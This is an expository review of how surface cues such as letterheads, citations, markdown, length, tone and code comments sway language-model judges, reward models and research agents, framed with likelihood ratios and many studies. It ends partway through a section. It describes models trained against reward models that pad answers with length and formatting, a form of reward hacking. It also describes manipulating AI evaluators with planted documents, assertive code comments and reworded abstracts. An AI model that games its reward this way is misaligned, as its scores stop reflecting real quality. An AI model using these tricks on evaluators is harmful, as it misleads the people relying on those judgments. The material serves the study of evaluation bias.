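# How surface credibility cues replace evidence in the judgments of language models

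## What a credibility cue is, and when it counts as evidence

A credibility cue is a feature that makes content look trustworthy without showing that it is true. Common examples are citations, author names, logos, official stamps and neat layout. People rely on these cues because nobody has time to check everything, and language models rely on them too. A language model is a program that learns from large quantities of text to predict what comes next, which allows it to answer questions, summarise documents and follow instructions. Companies and researchers now use these models to grade answers, review papers and act on documents from strangers, so a cue that affects the model's judgment may determine the outcome.

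It is false that patients bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus should drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms. One person might type this advice into a chat window and ask a model whether it is sound. Another might send the same sentence on a page with a hospital's letterhead and a journal reference. Unless the model opens the reference, the second version contains no more information about milk or bleeding than the first. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a similar test, in which researchers put this advice into a hospital discharge note and several models accepted it.

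In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how a document's format and apparent source affect research agents, which are language models that search, read and write up a report over many steps. For each of 100 research tasks, the team chose a false conclusion, had a model write documents supporting it, and put these among the documents the agents could find. Without the planted documents, none of the reports adopted the false conclusion. When the documents took the form of scientific papers from prestigious institutions, 61.0% of reports adopted it, on average across six combinations of model and agent software. The share fell to 46.2% for papers from obscure institutions and to 37.5% for social media posts from prestigious institutions. Some of the gap between papers and posts may come from differences in wording and detail, because a model wrote each document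 separately.

A judge is a language model that scores, compares or accepts answers, claims or documents. Zhu and colleagues used one to decide whether each finished report endorsed the false conclusion, and its decisions matched those of human annotators in 99.7% of a sample of 300. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) had a small model mark whether other models' answers contained falsehoods. Both teams told the judge in advance what to look for, so it had little need to rely on appearances. A judge that must work out for itself whether a claim is true has a harder task.

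Developers train a reward model to score answers, then train another model to earn high scores from it. If the reward model gives extra points for citations regardless of their quality, the second model will tend to learn to supply citations. Retrieval means giving a model documents to read before it answers, usually ones found by a search. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) explains that developers adopted retrieval because models that answer from memory often make things up. But the documents may contradict one another, and the model then has to favour one of them. Vision-language models take images as well as text as input, so logos and letterheads can reach them as pictures. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that a news outlet's logo alone, with the name hidden, is enough to shift such a model's judgment of credibility.

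### Evidence, provenance and cues

The evidence for a claim, its provenance, and the cues that suggest good provenance are different things, though they are easily confused. For the advice about milk, evidence would be a trial in which patients who drank milk bled less than patients who did not. Provenance is where a claim came from and how it reached the reader, including whether a doctor at the hospital wrote the note and whether anyone altered it on the way. The letterhead is a cue. It suggests that the hospital issued the page, and a page from a hospital is more likely to contain sound advice, but anyone with a copy of the letterhead can make a page that looks the same.

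An experiment can vary a claim's source separately from its supporting evidence. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) attributed 12 health claims to sources ranging from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and independently varied the evidence from a small pilot study with serious limitations to a randomised trial at several sites. A claim attributed to a Reddit user could therefore have strong evidence behind it, and one attributed to the World Health Organization could have weak evidence.

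Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, distinguish several parts of provenance. The source made the original observation, while a relay passes it on faithfully and adds nothing. Lineage is the path from the original record to the final report, and source history is how often a source's earlier reports turned out to be right. Lineage matters because repetition can look like corroboration. If three colleagues forward the same discharge note, the reader still has only one observation.

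A reader who wants to confirm who issued a document needs an authenticated channel, which establishes the issuer independently of how the document looks. A digital signature or a query to the issuer's own records can do this. Either one confirms only the issuer, so a page that really came from a hospital may still be wrong about milk.

### The likelihood ratio

None of this means that a letterhead is worthless. Whether a cue counts as evidence, and how strongly, depends on how much more often it accompanies true claims than false ones. This number is its likelihood ratio:

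likelihood ratio = (share of true claims with the cue) ÷ (share of false claims with the cue)

A ratio of 1 means that the cue is equally common on both and carries no information. A ratio above 1 should raise a reader's confidence, and a ratio below 1 should lower it. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new information, gives the size of the change. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

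odds after seeing the cue = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose half of the discharge instructions a model receives are sound, so the odds that any one of them is sound are 1 to 1 before the model reads it. Suppose also that 90% of the sound instructions carry a letterhead and only 10% of the unsound ones do. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 10 = 9, so a letterhead raises the odds to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. A model that trusts the letterhead to that degree is reasoning correctly, even though the letterhead contains no medical information about the oesophagus.

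The starting odds matter as much as the ratio. If only one document in ten is true, the starting odds are 1 to 9, and the same letterhead raises them to 1 to 1, a 50% probability that the document is true.

Many researchers take the logarithm of the odds, because the effects of successive pieces of evidence then add instead of multiplying. The change in the log-odds is the weight of evidence. With natural logarithms, a finding that multiplies the odds by 9 has a weight of about 2.2. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applies this measure to models that forecast whether a scientific hypothesis holds, for example that a drug lowers the activity of a gene. The change in a model's log-odds after it reads another finding measures the weight it gave that finding, separately from the probability it initially assigned to the hypothesis.

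When a document has several cues, their likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the cues occur independently of each other, both among true documents and among false ones. A letterhead and a reference that each have a ratio of 9 would then have a combined ratio of 81. But a forger who adds a letterhead will often add a reference too, so the second cue adds little to the first. A judge that counts every cue at full value will be far too confident in a thorough forgery.

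If a letterhead bears on the advice only by indicating who issued the page, it cannot be stronger evidence than knowing the issuer for certain. Suppose, with new numbers, that the hospital issued 90% of the sound instructions in circulation and 30% of the unsound ones. Knowing for certain that a page came from the hospital would then have a likelihood ratio of 3, so a letterhead's ratio could be at most 3, however hard it was to copy.

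### What cheap forgery does to a cue

If forgery becomes easy in the first example, true documents still carry the letterhead 90% of the time, but 60% of false ones now carry it too. The ratio drops to 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5. Starting from even odds, a document with the letterhead then has a 60% probability of being true.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True documents with the letterhead | 90% | 90% |
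| False documents with the letterhead | 10% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio | 9 | 1.5 |
| Probability that a document with the letterhead is true | 90% | 60% |

A model that still uses the old ratio will put the probability at 90%, which is 30 percentage points too high. The page itself is the same as before, but the model's assumption about the world is out of date. Language models are open to this error because they learn from text that people wrote in the past. Khurana and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to defer to citations by training on writing in which a citation served as a shortcut to trust.

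The cue had a high ratio because it was hard for the wrong people to produce. Michael Spence's work on signalling in the 1970s showed that a signal separates good candidates from bad ones when the good ones can send it more easily. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied how such a signal lost its value on Freelancer.com, where programmers apply for small jobs. Before language models were in wide use, employers preferred applicants whose proposals closely fitted the job. A proposal one standard deviation better tailored than average improved an applicant's chances as much as asking for $26 less, where bids ran from $30 to $250. This preference made sense because tailoring took effort, and effort predicted whether the applicant would finish the job. After language models spread, tailored proposals no longer predicted that, and employers were no longer willing to pay much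 extra for them. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a cover-letter tool on a large labour platform and found that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% after the tool arrived. The drop was larger among experienced employers, presumably because they had seen more evidence of what the letters were now worth.

The same cue can even count in favor of quality in one group of papers and against it in another. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Papers in more complex prose were more likely to reach a journal or conference if they were written without a language model's help, but less likely to if they showed signs of a model's help. If publication tracks quality, the likelihood ratio of elaborate prose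 was above 1 for the first group and below 1 for the second. This measurement is indirect, because the team inferred the use of a model from the wording of abstracts, and publication is a rough stand-in for quality. Still, the same reversal appeared in the scores that expert reviewers gave to 7,243 conference submissions.

Pictures are also becoming weaker evidence, because image generators can now present a false claim in what looks like a news page or an official document, as *False Claims, Credible Images* (2026) describes. The philosopher Don Fallis had already made the general argument about video. As Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) summarised it, people trust recordings partly because faking them used to take time and money. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), Fallis concluded that convincing fakes reduce the amount of information viewers get from videos, which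 would include genuine ones.

*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares, 2022) draws on theories of animal signalling to reply that the threat may be negligible even if false positives increase. A small increase weakens a cue only slightly. If forgers raise the share of false documents with a letterhead from 10% to 11%, the ratio falls only from 9 to about 8.2. The damage depends on how many false documents actually carry the cue, not just on whether it can be forged.

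A cue such as a letterhead has no single likelihood ratio, because the ratio also depends on which documents one counts. *Real Fakes*, an essay on the epistemology of online misinformation, points out that faked videos of politicians need not cast doubt on a video of one's friends. A harmless king snake that resembles a coral snake makes the pattern a poorer guide to snakes, but not to every animal. Similarly, a hospital's letterhead might be nearly worthless as evidence on an anonymous upload but quite informative on a page from the hospital's own patient portal.

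### Why ignoring every cue is also a mistake

The worked example shows why a judge should not disregard appearances altogether. After forgery has become easy, a judge sees 100 documents, half of them true. If it accepts only those with the letterhead, it will accept 45 true documents and 30 false ones, and reject 5 true ones and 20 false ones, so it will be right 65 times. A judge that ignores the letterhead and knows nothing else will be right about 50 times.

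Only 10% of true documents lack the letterhead, compared with 40% of false ones, so its absence has a likelihood ratio of 1 to 4 and lowers the probability that the document is true to 20%. Because letterheads are easy to forge, the presence of one has lost much more of its value as evidence than the absence of one has.

Caution also causes errors. Rejecting a sound answer or a genuine document is a false alarm, and the judge in the example raises 5 of them among 50 genuine documents. A judge that rejected everything would accept no forgeries but would raise 50 false alarms.

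Sources differ in reliability, and people who cannot tell them apart make worse decisions. Galdin and Silbert estimated the loss by modeling a freelance market in which written proposals no longer carried any information. In the model, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Ratings and other facts on workers' profiles could barely replace the proposals, since they explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. The employers Cui and colleagues studied switched to another cue, applicants' work histories, which are harder to fake than a letter.

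### How informative a cue is, and how much a judge uses it

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested how a source's credibility affects human readers. They gave Yale students articles on four disputed questions, including whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine. The versions of each article were identical except for the source named at the end. Some students read that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had written the submarine article, others that it came from *Pravda*; 94% of the class considered Oppenheimer trustworthy, while 1% considered *Pravda* trustworthy. Across the four topics, the net share of cases in which a reader moved towards the article's position was 23.0% with a trusted source and 6.6% with a distrusted one. Both groups learned the facts equally well. Four weeks later the difference in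 opinion had disappeared, apparently because readers no longer connected what they remembered with its source. Every article named a source, so the experiment cannot show whether trusted names made the articles more persuasive or distrusted names made them less so.

Half a century later, Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues (2002), in *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?*, asked 2,684 people to compare pairs of live websites and explain their ratings. Participants mentioned the look of the design in 46.1% of their comments, the identity of the site's operator in 8.8%, and privacy policies in fewer than 1%, although internet users in an earlier poll had called a privacy policy vital. In a parallel study, fifteen health and finance experts rated sites in their own fields and cared less about looks and more about the quality of the information. The 46.1% probably overstates how much people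 rely on looks when a decision matters to them, because the lay participants had little at stake (they took part to earn a donation for a charity) and "design look" was a broad category. Fogg and colleagues also insist that credibility is an observer's perception, not a property of the site.

Hovland and Weiss measured how much a source's name swayed their readers, but not how often *Pravda* was wrong about submarines, so nobody can say whether the students gave the name too much weight or too little. Research on human judgment has long distinguished how informative a cue is from how much a judge uses it. For language models, Zhang and colleagues add a distinction between cue identification and cue influence. Cue identification is whether a model can say, when asked, which source is more reliable. Cue influence is how much changing a cue changes the model's final judgment. Some of the models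 they tested named the better source almost every time yet hardly changed their choice when the sources swapped histories.

Researchers measure a cue's influence with a matched pair, two inputs that are identical except for the feature under test. For example, *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (2026) pairs the false claim that the Backstreet Boys formed in 1998 with the same claim attributed to experts at PopCulture.com. The verdict shift is the change in a judge's decisions when only the cue changes. Khurana and colleagues found that adding a citation, real or invented, raised the average rate of false answers in all seven models they tested.

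A verdict shift can be the correct response to a cue. In the worked example, the letterhead should move a judge from 50% to 90% when forgery is rare, but only from 50% to 60% when it is common. A 40-point shift is therefore correct in the first case and four times the correct size in the second, and not shifting at all is wrong in both. If an experimenter attaches the cue at random to true and false claims, its likelihood ratio within the experiment is exactly 1. A judge given this information should not shift its verdict, but a shift might be reasonable for a judge that treats the documents as typical of those outside the experiment.

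## Formatting, length and polished style

Two answers can state the same facts but differ in length, tone, bold text and lists. In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Chen and colleagues tested whether appearances sway people and language models when they judge answers. They used fake references to test for authority bias, which is extra trust in a claim because an authority seems to support it, and rich formatting to test for beauty bias, a preference for whatever looks better. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, report that fake references and rich formatting swayed both human judges and models.

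In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked how much style contributes to a judge's overall verdict. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, which ranks models by having a judge compare their answers to 500 questions with those of an early version of GPT-4. They told the judge to rate correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and to give an overall preference, without saying which criterion mattered most. Across four judges, the ranked models' style scores correlated almost perfectly with their overall scores, at an average of 0.999. The average was 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness. These correlations do not prove that style drove the verdicts, because the same judge gave all the scores and may have rated style higher in answers it already preferred.

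The team also altered the top-scoring model's answers and had a small judge, GPT-4o mini, score them again. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%, although the instructions for both rewrites said to keep every factual claim. The comparison is a little unfair to the judge, since the sarcasm ran through the whole answer while the error was in one place. Still, 13% is a small penalty for an error the researchers chose because it was conspicuous.

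### How votes turn into a taste for appearance

Much of this preference probably comes from people. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, examined 49,865 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. Winning answers averaged 192 words, compared with 160 for losing ones, and also contained more bold text and lists. Part of this preference is presumably sound, because a longer answer may cover more of the question.

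Developers use votes like these to train reward models. The usual method relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise wins and losses into ratings. The difference between a reward model's scores for two answers predicts the vote:

odds that A beats B = e^(score of A − score of B)

Training adjusts the scores to predict the recorded votes as well as possible. The votes show which answer won but not why, so if answers with lists win more often, the reward model can improve its predictions by adding a little to the score of every answer with a list. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that length counts for too much in the score because it is far easier to represent in a single number than conciseness.

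Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for this process in 2,500 pairs of answers from the training data of four reward models. When only one answer in a pair had a list-like structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. The researchers then had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature without changing the rest, and compared the reward models' choices with people's. The choices mostly matched on structure, but the reward models went against the majority of people in more than half of the jargon pairs. The models had apparently developed a strong preference for jargon from a slight one in the annotators' choices, and readers did not share that strong preference.

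A reward model can learn to prefer lists or bold text from very little skewed data. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues first trained a reward model on data without any lists, and it chose the version with a list in 51.0% of matched pairs, close to chance. They then trained another on the same data plus pairs in which an answer with a list beat the same answer without one. These pairs made up only 0.7% of the data, but the new model chose the list 77.5% of the time. The same proportion of pairs favouring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88.0%.

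Training another model against the reward model then amplifies the preference. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers contain a list. It writes two answers to each question, the reward model picks one, and the developer trains the model to write more like the picks. Suppose also that when only one of the two answers has a list, the reward model picks it 75% of the time. Both answers will have a list for 4% of questions, and exactly one will for 32%, so the share of picks with a list will be

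4% + 0.75 × 32% = 28%

If the model learns to match that share and the process repeats, lists will appear in about 50% of answers after three rounds and 74% after five. The reward model's preference stays the same throughout, and the content of the answers may not improve.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues observed the same tendency in real training. They compared training on a single batch of scored answers with training in rounds, where the model writes new answers each time and the reward model scores them. Training in rounds produced considerably more bold text and lists. After one round on 20,000 prompts, the model was already about as skewed toward this formatting as one trained on a single batch of 60,000. The trained model used more of this formatting even when the reward model's training data contained none of it.

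Length has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues describe work by Singhal and colleagues in which answers grew steadily longer during training, padded with repetition and empty phrases. Longer answers accounted for a large part of the apparent improvement, as measured by the reward model's scores.

### Bold text in the Compar:IA arena

Compar:IA is a website run by the French government on which visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for one of the answers. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,113 of these comparisons among 116 models. They extended the Bradley–Terry model so that a vote could depend on formatting as well as on which models wrote the answers:

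log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + (weight of bold × difference in bold) + similar terms for headings, lists, emoji and code blocks

The analysis fits all the strengths and weights to the votes together. It measures the difference in bold text in standard deviations, a unit based on how much pairs of answers typically differ. The weight of bold was about 0.174. Because e^0.174 is about 1.19, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 19.0% higher odds of winning. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, the one with one standard deviation more bold text would have a 54% chance of winning instead of 50%.

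The association between bold and votes does not show that adding bold to an answer would win it more votes. The equation includes each model's strength, so the estimate for bold isn't inflated merely because good models tend to use a lot of it. But a single model writes better and worse answers, and the better ones may also be more structured. The estimate also depends on which other features are in the equation, because formatting features tend to occur together. Bold went with 27.0% higher odds of winning when considered alone, 19.0% with the other formatting features included, and 11.0% once the researchers added length and several measures of language. Isolating the effect of bold would require adding it at random to one of two identical answers.

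The association was also much stronger among visitors who voted after a single exchange (30.1%) than among those who had continued the conversation (7.4%). Perhaps bold text matters most when voters have little other information. But visitors chose whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

After correction for formatting, the ratings still had a correlation of 0.985 with the originals. Yet 87 of the 116 models had a statistically significant change in rating, and some moved far in the ranking. For example, Mistral Large fell from 3rd to 24th and GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. The correlation stayed high because it mostly reflects the wide gap between the strongest and weakest models, while even a small change in rating can move a model past many close competitors. Correcting for length and language as well lowered the correlation to 0.931 and moved 36 models by at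 least ten places.

The evidence does not support treating the corrected ranking as the true one. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with seven benchmarks of ability that do not depend on votes. The ranking corrected for formatting agreed slightly less well with all seven, though each difference was small enough to be due to chance. The correction may have removed some information about quality along with the bias.

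### The same content in different formats

Matched pairs avoid this problem. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown (notation for headings, bold text and lists). Other pairs matched an answer with a version almost three times as long that added nothing of substance. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. Soumik measured bias as the share of verdicts for the markdown or longer answer minus the share against it, so 0 means no preference and 1 means that answer always wins.

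| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

The preference for markdown was stronger and more consistent than the preference for length, which varied from judge to judge, with two slightly preferring shorter answers. But when Soumik cut the shorter answer off partway, every judge chose the complete one at least 88% of the time, so none of them simply favoured short answers.

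These judges are at least a generation old, and newer ones seem harder to sway. Lukassen and colleagues tested seven language models, five of them from 2026, and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. Typed decision models are much cheaper to run, but they were more biased than the 2026 language models, and tone affected them most. Rewriting the better of two answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone lowered a typical one's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Both answers in these pairs reached the correct result, so a judge swayed by tone chose a less clear answer, not a false one.

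### Programs that look different and do the same thing

Code allows a stricter test, because whether a program solves the problem does not depend on how it looks. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected 2,000 programs that people had submitted to beginners' programming contests, half of them correct and half wrong. They made superficial changes that did not affect what the programs did, then asked language models from 2024 and 2025 whether each program was correct.

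The largest effects came from comments, which are notes that the computer ignores when it runs a program. Adding a comment that merely asserted the code was correct raised the share of correct Python programs that Llama 3.1 70B accepted from 49.0% to 83.3%, and the share of wrong ones from 16.5% to 41.9%. The model's acceptance therefore became weaker evidence that a program worked, because correct programs were now about twice as likely as wrong ones to be accepted, instead of about three times. GPT-4o was less susceptible, but the share of wrong Python programs it accepted still rose from 36.9% to 49.0%. Comments that misdescribed the program's task had the opposite effect, lowering the share of correct Java programs that GPT-4o accepted from 86.5% to 59.8%.

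Such a comment might be somewhat informative in everyday code, if programmers rarely call broken code correct. But the judges were given the program and could have traced what it did.

Changes without any such claim mattered less. Renaming variables changed accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on average, and adding an unused function changed it by 3.1 points, in no consistent direction. Adding eight unused functions to each program had a clearer effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 53% of the wrong Python programs, up from 37%, and 89% of the correct ones, up from 80%. It became more lenient towards both, as one would expect from a judge that gives credit for length.

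### Reworded abstracts and AI reviewers

Journals and conferences have begun to use language models in peer review, where no test can settle whether a verdict is right. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 80 papers rejected by conferences. They had a model reword only the abstracts, about 3.5% of each paper's text. AI reviewers then rated each version, old and new, eight times on a ten-point scale.

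With the best of three kinds of rewording for each paper, ratings rose by a statistically significant amount for about 38% of the papers. Luck could explain only part of this, since each kind had about a 5% chance of passing the test by accident, or at most 15% for the three together. Among the papers whose ratings clearly rose, the average gain was 1.31 points when Gemini 3 Flash was the reviewer and 0.88 when GPT-5.4 Mini was. These averages overstate the typical gain because they leave out the other papers. Ratings rose most often for papers the AI reviewer had originally rejected, more than half of which improved.

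One kind of rewording exaggerated the paper's contribution, so it could mislead a reviewer about substance as well as style. The most effective kind, however, was a new abstract that stayed faithful to the paper. The results were weaker for journal articles. Of 20 papers from *Nature Communications*, four improved significantly with Gemini 3 Flash and one with GPT-5.4 Mini. Chance alone would produce one improvement in 20. These articles were about twice as long as the conference papers, so the abstract made up less of what the reviewer read.

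A second team found a larger effect by revising more of each paper. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, changed the presentation of more than 500 recent preprints but kept the data, figures, equations and proofs fixed. Scores from three AI reviewers rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. Reframing the work raised scores far more than polishing sentences or tables did.

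### When good formatting is a real merit

Much of this may not be bias, because headings and lists can make answers easier to navigate and use. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, which found that headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people remember and apply what they were learning. Votes on Compar:IA also suggest that people value some formatting mainly where it is useful. More code blocks went with 13.1% higher odds of winning when the task was to write code, but 6.1% lower odds when it was to write prose. A judge asked to predict which answer readers will find more helpful should therefore give formatting some credit.

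Readability justifies only as much preference for markdown as readers themselves show. Soumik showed 30 of the markdown and prose pairs to two people, who preferred markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the five model judges preferred it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs, while GPT-4o preferred it in 53%, close to the human figure. The human figure is uncertain because there were only two annotators, but readability would have to matter far more than they thought to justify a rate of 97%.

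Readability cannot explain a preference for features that make a text harder to read. Moon and colleagues replaced meaningful variable names with strings of 24 random letters, which should make a program harder for a person to follow. Gemini 2.0 Flash then called more of these programs correct, and the share of wrong Python programs it accepted rose from 37% to 48%. The reward models' preference for jargon, which Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people did not share, is also hard to defend on grounds of readability.

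How helpful a text is to readers has no bearing on whether it is true. A tidy program that gives the wrong output is still wrong, and a clearer abstract does not make an experiment more rigorous. If AI reviewers had only been rewarding clarity, the reworded abstracts should mainly have raised presentation scores. Li and colleagues found that soundness and contribution scores rose more than presentation scores, and that the new abstracts were no more fluent than the old ones by a standard automatic measure. Yang and colleagues also found that AI reviewers could mistake a discussion of a weakness for a solution to it.

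A judge that cannot check the content might still treat good formatting as a sign of a capable author. This would have worked to some extent on Compar:IA, where models that used more bold text, lists and headings tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.60). But those ratings come from the same votes that formatting may have influenced, so the true correlation with quality could be lower. The correlation is also likely to weaken as weak models learn to produce the same formatting.

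## Citations and references attached to a claim

Unlike bold text, a citation points to something a reader could check. A model that looks up the cited paper can find out whether it exists and supports the claim. Many models used as judges never do this, because they have no search tool or haven't been told to use one. They see only a few words, typically an author's name, a journal and a year.

The simplest experiment adds a citation to a false claim. In *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies*, Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) built FalseCite, a set of about 82,000 false claims about science, history, politics and popular culture. Each claim appears alone, with a random made-up citation, and with a made-up citation that matches its topic. Random citations raised GPT-4o mini's error rate from 24.0% to 63.6%, and matched ones raised it to 61.0%. Error rates for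 the two smaller models tested, Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B, rose by 8 to 19 percentage points.

The labels behind this apparent deference to authority are unreliable. GPT-4.1 decided which replies were errors, and it was right 75.2% of the time on a separate test of the same skill. Mao and colleagues told it to judge the claim and ignore the citation, but it still marked replies as errors when they contained a wildly implausible citation. Random pairing produces more implausible citations than matching does, which may be why random citations seemed to do more harm. Because every claim was false, the experiment also cannot show whether citations make a model more credulous or just less accurate.

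### The AuthorityBench experiment

Khurana and colleagues' AuthorityBench contains 110,282 claims from general knowledge, science, medicine and law, half of them true. They paired true and false claims with real and fabricated citations, which gave four conditions of about 55,000 prompts each, and also tested every claim without a citation. A fabricated citation combines a surname, a journal and a year to describe a paper that does not exist.

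Three small models answered the full set, and four other models answered a balanced subset of 15,000 prompts. Qwen3-8B, another small model, graded the answers. The table shows the effect of fabricated citations.

| Model | Error rate on true claims with a fabricated citation | Change from no citation (points) | Errors on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | +22.3 | Fewer |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 37.3% | +19.6 | Fewer |
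| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | +15.0 | Fewer |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | +10.2 | More |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | +3.8 | More |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | +3.7 | More |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | +3.2 | No clear change |

Every model made more errors on true claims when a fabricated citation was present. On false claims, the citation lowered the error rates of Llama, GPT and Claude by 6.5 to 13.9 percentage points but raised those of the two Gemma models and Phi by up to 4.6 points. Khurana and colleagues call a true claim with a fabricated citation the worst condition for every model, but their own baselines contradict this for Gemma 3 4B, which had an error rate of 24.1% in that condition and 42.2% on false claims with no citation.

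The journal's prestige made almost no difference to the effect of citing an invented paper. AuthorityBench sorted 480 journals and other outlets into four tiers, and error rates varied by only 0.5 to 3.7 points across the tiers, in no consistent order. Zhu and colleagues did find an effect of prestige, but in whole documents whose wording also varied, whereas AuthorityBench changed only the journal's name.

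The wording around the citation mattered more, with differences of 4 to 17 points between formats. Opening the sentence with "According to" and the source was the most or second most harmful format for five of the seven models. Giving only an author and a year was the least harmful for six.

### Did the models trust the citations?

A model that simply accepted claims because they had citations should have made fewer errors on true claims, but none of the seven models did so when the citations were fabricated. The results for Llama, GPT and Claude look more like a general tendency to reject claims, which would produce more errors on true claims and fewer on false ones.

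If every error on a true claim was a rejection and every error on a false claim was an acceptance, Llama accepted about 79% of true claims and 40% of false ones without citations. With fabricated citations, it accepted about 56% and 26%. In both cases, it was roughly twice as likely to accept a true claim as a false one. The fabricated citations made Llama reject more claims of both kinds, but had little effect on how well it distinguished true claims from false ones.

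The Gemma models and Phi made more errors on both kinds of claim, which neither trust in the citations nor suspicion of them would explain. Perhaps the extra words distracted them.

All of this depends on what the grader counted as an error. Consider a true claim with an invented reference, and some replies a model might give:

- The claim is true, but the cited paper does not seem to exist.
- The claim cannot be confirmed, because the cited paper cannot be found.
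- The claim is true, as the cited paper shows.
- The claim is false.

The first reply is right about both the claim and the paper. The second is cautious, which is reasonable if the model does not know the answer. The third is right about the claim but endorses an invented paper. Only the last denies a fact. The grader was told whether the claim was true and given details of the source, and it returned a single yes or no. It could have marked the second reply as an error for not confirming a true claim, or the third for repeating a false reference. Khurana and colleagues interpret the rise as models denying correct facts, but the published rates do not separate denial from justified doubt. Grading each reply's verdict on the claim separately from its verdict on the citation would show whether that interpretation is right.

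Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models, by up to 15.6 points for GPT 5.4 mini, compared with 19.6 points for fabricated ones. This is partial evidence that GPT was not reacting only to invented papers. However, a model without a search tool often cannot distinguish real papers from invented ones, so it may have treated both as doubtful.

The model may also have had good reason to doubt the real citations. In every condition, half of the citations came from a different domain than the claim, so a medical paper could appear next to a point of law, which might make a careful human reader hesitate too. A "real" citation is therefore one whose publication exists, whether or not it supports the claim. DeepSeek's error rate on legal claims was 7.0% with legal citations and 35.7% with citations from other domains.

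The problem is most serious for general knowledge, which makes up about a fifth of the claims. These claims came from Wikipedia and had no academic references, so the team filled in "real" citations from the other three domains and flagged them as not matching the claim. Because no citation in this domain supported its claim, whether or not the publication existed, comparing real and fabricated citations there cannot show how models respond to genuine support. The most dramatic results also come from this domain: with fabricated citations, Llama's error rate on true claims was 77.9% and Claude's was 77.4%. Those figures do not depend on the filled-in citations, but the models may have made some of the errors because a journal reference is an odd thing to attach to an everyday fact.

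The grader is another source of uncertainty. Telling it which claims were true made grading easier, and two researchers who labelled a sample of 1,500 answers agreed 90.7% of the time. But their agreement with each other does not show how often the grader was wrong in each condition. If it made the same mistakes with and without citations, the comparison would mostly hold. If it misjudged hedged replies more often, and citations caused more hedging, it would create a difference where none existed. Three or four additional mistakes per hundred answers would be enough to produce the smallest effects, of 3 to 4 points. The effects of 15 points or more are much harder to explain this way.

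Finally, AuthorityBench has no control that adds words to the claim without adding authority, such as "According to my neighbour". The flat results for prestige and the large differences between formats suggest that such wording might have had a considerable effect by itself. *Resistant to Lawyers, Defeated by Disagreement* describes a related confusion in tests of legal models. One model ranked second-safest on a standard test of resistance to authority, yet kept its correct answers under repeated pressure on fewer than 7% of items. It abandoned most of them after ordinary disagreement, before any mention of a professional credential. If the credential and the disagreement had been introduced together, researchers would have wrongly attributed these losses to the credential.

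### References added to answers in a comparison

AuthorityBench tests single claims. Three studies from 2024 tested references inside longer answers and documents, with mixed results. The models they tested are long out of date, so the studies are mainly useful as history and for their designs.

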